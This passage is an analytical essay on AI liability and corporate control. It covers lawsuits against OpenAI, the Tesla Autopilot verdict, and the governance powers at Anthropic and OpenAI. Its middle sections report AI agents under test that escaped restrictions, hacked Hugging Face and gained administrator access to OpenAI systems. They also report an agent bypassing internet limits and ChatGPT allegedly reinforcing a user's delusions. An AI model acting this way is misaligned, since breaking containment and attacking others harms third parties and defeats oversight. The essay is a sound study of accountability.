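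Parental controls also do nothing for people whom an adult user harms. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Lawsuits for both estates allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the case from Soelberg's estate continue alongside the one from Adams's estate, which is in state court. If the allegations are true, no control on Adams's own account could have protected her, because the conversations were her son's.

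### Suing over safety claims

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. For example, the states cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

A claim of this kind depends on the difference between what a company promises and what it delivers. OpenAI could reduce its exposure by making ChatGPT safer or, more cheaply, by promising less. Promising less would not protect it from a claim for the injury itself. If the states win mainly on OpenAI's statements, other developers may become more cautious about announcing safety commitments.

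The states' officials present the suits as a substitute for slow legislation. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) quotes Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, calling it "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 bills had not received a committee vote. Iowa's Brenna Bird objected to Altman's remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Some accidents are also acceptable in the economic models, but under strict liability OpenAI would have to pay for them.

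### Carmakers and responsibility for a crash

In April 2019, a driver in Florida turned on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Electrek).

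Tesla appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, November 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replied that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Both accounts can be true, since a driver may be reckless partly because a company has led him to trust the system too much.

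Three state attorneys general asked the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $129 million. Business groups also supported Tesla, warning that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang (2026), in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that punitive damages encourage companies to make safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The business groups and the lawyers both have a financial interest in the outcome, and neither prediction can be tested on this verdict because Tesla has not yet had to accept it.

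In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to update Autopilot's software after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. The recall came 20 months before the verdict. Lawsuits already pending may have made Tesla more willing to cooperate, but the regulator's investigation was the immediate cause.

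Companies can also respond to liability by trying to change the law. According to 凤凰网, a lobbying firm in Florida had recently begun working for Tesla on liability for driver-assistance systems. A Florida bill would have limited manufacturers' liability for these systems and made punitive damages harder to obtain, but it stalled in committee in March 2026.

When Mercedes-Benz introduced its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, it said it would accept liability for crashes the system caused while driving. Drivers could look away from the road but had to take over when alerted. At first, the system worked only on suitable stretches of motorway at speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour.

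This fits Shavell's prediction that a firm that pays for accidents will limit a risky activity as well as take care. But the limits may have come first, since accepting liability costs little for a system that drives slowly on easy roads. International regulations also imposed the speed limit at the time. Even so, Mercedes-Benz's promise gave it a direct financial reason to make sure the car could drive safely before telling people they could look away. Tesla left drivers responsible for supervising Autopilot, so more of the loss from a driver's inattention could fall on the driver or the people he hit.

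### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents with reduced safety restrictions when some of them gained access to the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). OpenAI had not yet launched one of the models involved, so the harm came from a decision about testing, in which Hugging Face had no part.

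Hugging Face itself had to contain and investigate the attack. Commercial AI tools refused to process the evidence because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. The company then used an open model on its own computers to review more than 17,000 actions, according to *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026).

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of the agents' actions and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cybersecurity work. He did not sue. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote in July. The computing power would have helped other potential victims as well as Hugging Face, but Delangue could not compel OpenAI to provide it without a legal claim.

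Hugging Face hosts models for much of the industry and may have valued its relations with developers more than any damages it could win. Victims who depend on a company may be slow to sue it, which weakens liability even when the harm is serious and its source is known. In this case, other parties brought the claims, but only after OpenAI had begun to pause some of its work.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
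| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| Early August | Fifteen states tell OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the attack |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause after another incident |
| 29 September | Press reports a lawsuit by a public-interest law group |
| 14 October | Eight states sue, citing rogue agents as well as harm to users |
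| 16 November | California sues |

A law group argued that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It asked a court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 separate attacks. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the penalty depends more on how the court counts violations than on the damage. If the court counted 80 violations, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total, far less than the cost of a $40 million testing programme. If it counted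 each of the 17,000 actions that Hugging Face reviewed, they would owe $85 million.

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and is asking for court orders restricting what the company does. An order limiting unsafe tests could cost OpenAI more than the penalties because it could delay new models. No court had ruled on the allegations when California filed its suit.

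### Why OpenAI paused

The August pause covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, OpenAI stopped that run after an agent in training bypassed internet restrictions. It then announced a pause in other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters later relayed a report that OpenAI also shelved an October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

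The company announced both pauses without a court order, and the states and the law group had not yet sued. Liability may still have mattered. The 15 states had warned OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and had told it to preserve evidence (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*). Journalists were also investigating the incident, and senators were calling for new laws. Any of these could have persuaded managers to pause.

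OpenAI also had a reason to stop for the sake of its own security. California alleges that agents compromised the company's infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. A developer that cannot control its agents may lose its own data or models, so it has some reason to contain them even if it owes outsiders nothing. This protects outsiders only where the dangers to them and to the developer overlap.

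The benefit of the pauses depends on what OpenAI changed during them. A spokesperson said in October that the company had strengthened safeguards across its research systems and notified affected organisations. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* said it was unclear whether the August slowdown had made development safer. The September incident came less than a month after the largest run resumed, so the first round of changes did not prevent every escape.

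OpenAI decided for itself when to end its own pauses, but some of the later lawsuits ask judges to order pauses. Arkansas wants tests of advanced models halted until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. The campaign group Public Citizen and other organisations have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, asking for a broader pause in AI development (Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026)).

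## Who can stop a deployment: control rights in company documents and law

The lawsuits that ask judges to halt OpenAI's tests seek a decision before anyone gets hurt, which damages cannot provide. A firm can pay no more in damages than its assets and insurance cover, and Anthropic has warned investors that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe. For harm on that scale, outsiders need someone with a reason to protect them and the power to delay or stop the deployment.

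In the earlier example, a developer with $2 billion in assets considers a launch that has a 20% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. It expects to gain $2 billion, while outsiders expect to lose $3 billion after compensation. If a body acting for those outsiders could veto the launch, the developer would have to offer them at least $3 billion for their consent, which is more than it expects to gain, so the launch would not happen.

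A veto can also block a good launch. If the chance of harm were only 1%, the launch would be worth $2.8 billion to society, but outsiders would still expect to lose $150 million after compensation. A body that counted only their losses would refuse. The developer could afford to pay $150 million for consent, but it cannot practically negotiate with millions of strangers. Whoever holds the veto therefore has to weigh the benefits as well as the risks.

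### Deciding what a contract leaves open

A safety policy can list the tests a model must pass, but a model may pass them all and then do something nobody anticipated, and somebody must then decide what to do. Economists call the power to make decisions that contracts and laws leave open a residual control right. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) and *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treat this right as the essence of ownership.

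Their theory explains why it matters who holds the right. Suppose the software firm in the booking example could spend $30,000 adapting its agent to a developer's model, which would raise the two firms' joint profit by $50,000. If the developer can cut off access, it can demand a new deal once the firm has spent the money. If they then split the gain equally, the software firm gets $25,000, which is less than it spent, so it would not adapt the agent. If it had a secure right to keep using the model, it would keep the whole $50,000 and do the work. But the developer would then have less reason to spend money on improvements for that firm.

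In these models, the parties always agree on whatever is best for them jointly once the unforeseen event occurs. The guesthouse owner takes no part in that negotiation, so the developer and the software firm may agree to keep a faulty agent running because it suits them both, without having to consider the harm to her server.

### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus splits control between a trust and the company's seven founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. One share, held by a company of the founders, carries 50.1% of that vote, although the founders own about 10% of Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

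| Holder | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four directors, with extra approval needed for one seat | Manage the company or dismiss its chief executive |
| Founders' company | Decide the other three seats and most shareholder votes | Elect the trust's directors |
| Public shareholders | Cast the remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Outvote founders who agree with one another |
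| Amazon and Google | Collect their share of profits and enforce their supply contracts | Vote on general matters |
| Employees | Vote on a narrow set of issues | Vote on a release |

A majority of the founders decides how their share votes. If they cannot agree, its votes follow the split among public shareholders (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public investors could therefore decide a question that divided the founders. The trust's power has no end date, but the founders' share disappears after a 450-day transition, which begins if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days.

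The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and one was vacant when the company filed its prospectus. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that the trustees choose their successors by majority vote but must first notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The notice doesn't let her veto a trustee, but she learns of the choice in time to argue against it.

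The extra approval required for one of the trust's four seats could deprive the trust's side of its majority. If nobody approved a candidate and the seat stayed empty, the board would have three directors elected by the trust and three elected by the founders.

### Who could block a release of Claude

Anthropic's executives normally decide how to build and release its Claude models. The company's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, said he had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

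Delaware law partly fills this gap by placing a corporation's business under the direction of its board. A majority of directors could therefore order a release delayed, even though the prospectus does not mention releases. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

The trustees would have to act through the directors, which would take longer. Suppose the executives planned a release for Friday. To stop it, a trustee would have to hear about it, persuade most of the other trustees that it was too dangerous, and then persuade the directors. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace those they had elected, and the new majority could stop the release or dismiss the chief executive. The threat of replacement might be enough, but only if the trustees knew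 about the danger early.

When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it gave the trustees a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This right does not help if executives approve a release without asking the board.

Observers also disagree about how secure the trust is. In June 2026, before Anthropic published its new share structure, Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The blog thezvi, after a close reading of the prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If so, the trust can restrain the founders only when employees do not side with them.

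The founders' majority protects Anthropic from investors who want a faster launch. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company warns in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. But the founders have financial interests too. Their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and even if they gave away 80%, as they have pledged, they would keep about $30 billion.

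Anthropic's suppliers could also make a delay expensive without voting on it. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing power, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The roughly $117 billion that Anthropic kept from its share sales would cover those bills, so it could survive a delay of some months. A long pause would be harder to survive because its commitments over a longer period total about $900 billion.

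### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI gives its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, more formal power than Anthropic gives its trust. The foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker traces these powers to an agreement that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025.

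For an ordinary release, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough. An ordinary release does not need the committee's approval, but the committee can intervene, so its power depends on what its members know before the launch.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to restrain. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that such people would find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are less closely tied to the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano attends the business's board meetings without a vote.

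In November 2023, an earlier OpenAI board used its power to dismiss Altman, but he was back within five days. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares. An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. Even so, directors who stopped a profitable launch could face the same opposition.

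Hart and Moore's theory helps explain the directors' defeat. Whoever controls a company's assets has power over the people who need those assets to do their work. OpenAI's researchers could have continued their work elsewhere, so the directors risked being left in control of a company with few staff. A safety committee will have the same trouble unless the employees who would carry out a launch support its decision to stop it.

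### A pledge that Anthropic rewrote

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more powerful models to stronger safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, quotes a passage saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if development outruns those safeguards. Employees reportedly told one critic that the policy bound them like Ulysses, who was tied to the mast as he sailed past the sirens.

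In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic explained that if it paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The newsletter vizierprime called this an escape clause, because Anthropic's promise now depends on what its competitors do.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports Anthropic's reason. But Anthropic itself decides whether its rivals are close and careless enough to excuse it from pausing, and it has a large financial interest in the answer.

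Anthropic could remove the pledge without any outsider's consent because the policy was its own document. OpenAI's agreement with California is harder to escape because OpenAI would have to ask the attorneys general to modify it. An expert quoted by Fortune thought OpenAI might do so if the structure got in the way of a share sale.

Anthropic may also have less time for safeguards in the future. According to CBS News, the company told investors that AI systems that help build their successors could advance too quickly for it to evaluate and protect each new model. Thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not build such systems.

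### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, not because a court or regulator ordered it to. Someone inside the company had the information and the authority to stop a launch.

The decision came during the intense scrutiny that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing a few weeks earlier, so it still had a leading product during the delay. A start-up with one model and little cash would have found the same decision much harder.

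The case also does not prove that the safety committee could overrule Altman, because he can cancel a release himself, and a chief executive may want to cancel one that threatens the company's customers or reputation. The committee's power matters when a release endangers outsiders and the chief executive wants to go ahead.

### Outsiders who can see, advise or stop

Several recent arrangements give people outside the company a role before harm occurs. Some let them see test results, some let them advise managers, and a few let them stop a deployment.

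In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company and examine its models. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Thezvi notes that Anthropic does not intend to slow down on its own, so an evaluator who finds a danger can warn managers but cannot force them to delay a deployment.

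An evaluator's written warning of a danger can still affect a company's decision through liability. If the company launches anyway, victims may find it much easier to prove carelessness. The higher chance of having to pay damages could make further tests worthwhile, unless the company's contract with the evaluator kept the report secret.

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 that provides for outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee. Illinois's SB 315 makes audits mandatory, which prevents the most secretive firms from opting out, while California's SB 813 lets developers decide whether to be audited. Auditors can still only inspect and report, unless a law requires someone to act on their reports.

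A state governor can act faster than a legislature, but an executive order such as California's N-9-26 directs state agencies, so a governor would generally need a statute to gain a new power to block a private company's release.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $35 billion in revenue, roughly what Anthropic took in over the year to September 2026, 3% is about $1.05 billion. A developer that expected to earn $3 billion from a launch might prefer to pay one such fine. The Commission's power also covers only the European market, but an agent running elsewhere can still crash servers in Europe.

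The clearest example of an outside party stopping a deployment came in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on one of Anthropic's most powerful models. The company had dismissed White House concerns that people could bypass the safeguards on its Fable 5 model. Anthropic disabled two models, and its staff hurried to Washington to negotiate. The company was preparing to sell shares at the time, and Semafor observed that it is hard to sell a company to investors when a key product is off the market.

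| Arrangement | Power of the outsider | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | See and advise | Yes, because it chose to invite them |
| Auditors under the White House accord | See | Yes, because the accord is voluntary |
| Audits under Illinois SB 315 | See | Not lawfully |
| European Commission under the AI Act | See and stop | Not without risking a fine |
| US export controls of June 2026 | Stop | Not lawfully |

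The timing of a stop order matters as much as who can issue it. Just Security points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can withdraw the copies. An order to stop such a release therefore works only if it comes beforehand.

Power over releases would not have protected Hugging Face either, because OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test. Embedded evaluators might have noticed the danger because they see tests as well as finished products, but to prevent such an attack, an outsider would need the power to stop a test.

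### Objections to outside control

The White House adviser David Sacks has promoted the view that Anthropic asks for regulation mainly to serve its own interests. On this view, large companies can afford licences and audits that would keep smaller rivals out. Newcomer answers that Anthropic's message is sincere, but a sincere company can still profit from a rule that excludes its competitors. A better answer is to apply the rule only to models above a high level of capability, so that the travel agency's software supplier never needs a licence.

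Auditors may also go easy on a client that can replace them, though they would have less reason to if a public body assigned them. Regulators may grow too close to the few developers they supervise, and changing who assigns the auditors would not help with that, because some officials would still hope to work for the developers later.

Delay is costly when the model turns out to be safe. If a launch would bring society $3 billion of benefits in its first year, a three-month review costs up to $750 million of them. Preventing a one-in-20 chance of a $15 billion loss would be worth the same amount. A long review may also miss harms that appear only in use, though the two-stage approval that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend would partly address this problem.

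The June export controls also show how politics can affect the decision. Anthropic was already in a series of disputes with the White House, including one over the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous weapons. The government may have had good evidence about Fable 5's safeguards, but a company that fears punishment for an unrelated dispute will be less willing to report its own test results. Published reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make such retaliation harder. They would also delay an emergency stop, so a law could let officials act at once and require them to justify the order within days.

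Critics doubt that the people who can stop a model know enough about it. Anthropic's four trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist. Thezvi calls the trust a good governance body, not an AI safety body. The trustees could hire experts or rely on embedded evaluators. They also need not know how to repair a dangerous model to refuse it. They can ask the developer to prove that it is safe, as drug regulators do, although this works only if they can recognise a weak proof.

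### Whether the people at risk get a vote

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the company's public mission, and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" (prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). If a Claude agent crashes the guesthouse owner's server, she is in the last group.

She has no way to enforce that duty. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company do not owe the duty to the people its conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance the interests, and in a listed company they need shares worth at least $2 million or 2% of the total, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, she would have to buy about 24,000 shares to sue. Her shares would also carry votes, but the founders could outvote her and every other public shareholder combined.

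The trustees are supposed to consider people like her, but she cannot elect or remove them. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose one another. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this arrangement could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the reliance on five people's character "a gamble of sorts".

Public officials offer her a more direct form of representation. California's voters elect the attorney general who negotiated the agreement with OpenAI, and American voters choose the president whose administration restricted Anthropic's model. She has a small say in both if she lives in California, but none if her guesthouse is in Portugal, where an agent can reach her server just as easily. She would then depend on the European Commission, whose members she does not elect directly and which has power over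 a model only within the EU market.

Millions of people who each face a tiny risk have little reason to study a model's test results, so letting them vote on every release would not protect them. A legislature could instead require a developer to give one or two board seats to directors whom a public body appoints to represent outsiders. Two directors out of seven could not block a launch alone, but they could see the test results before the release date and alert a regulator with the power to stop it, if the law let them share what they learned.
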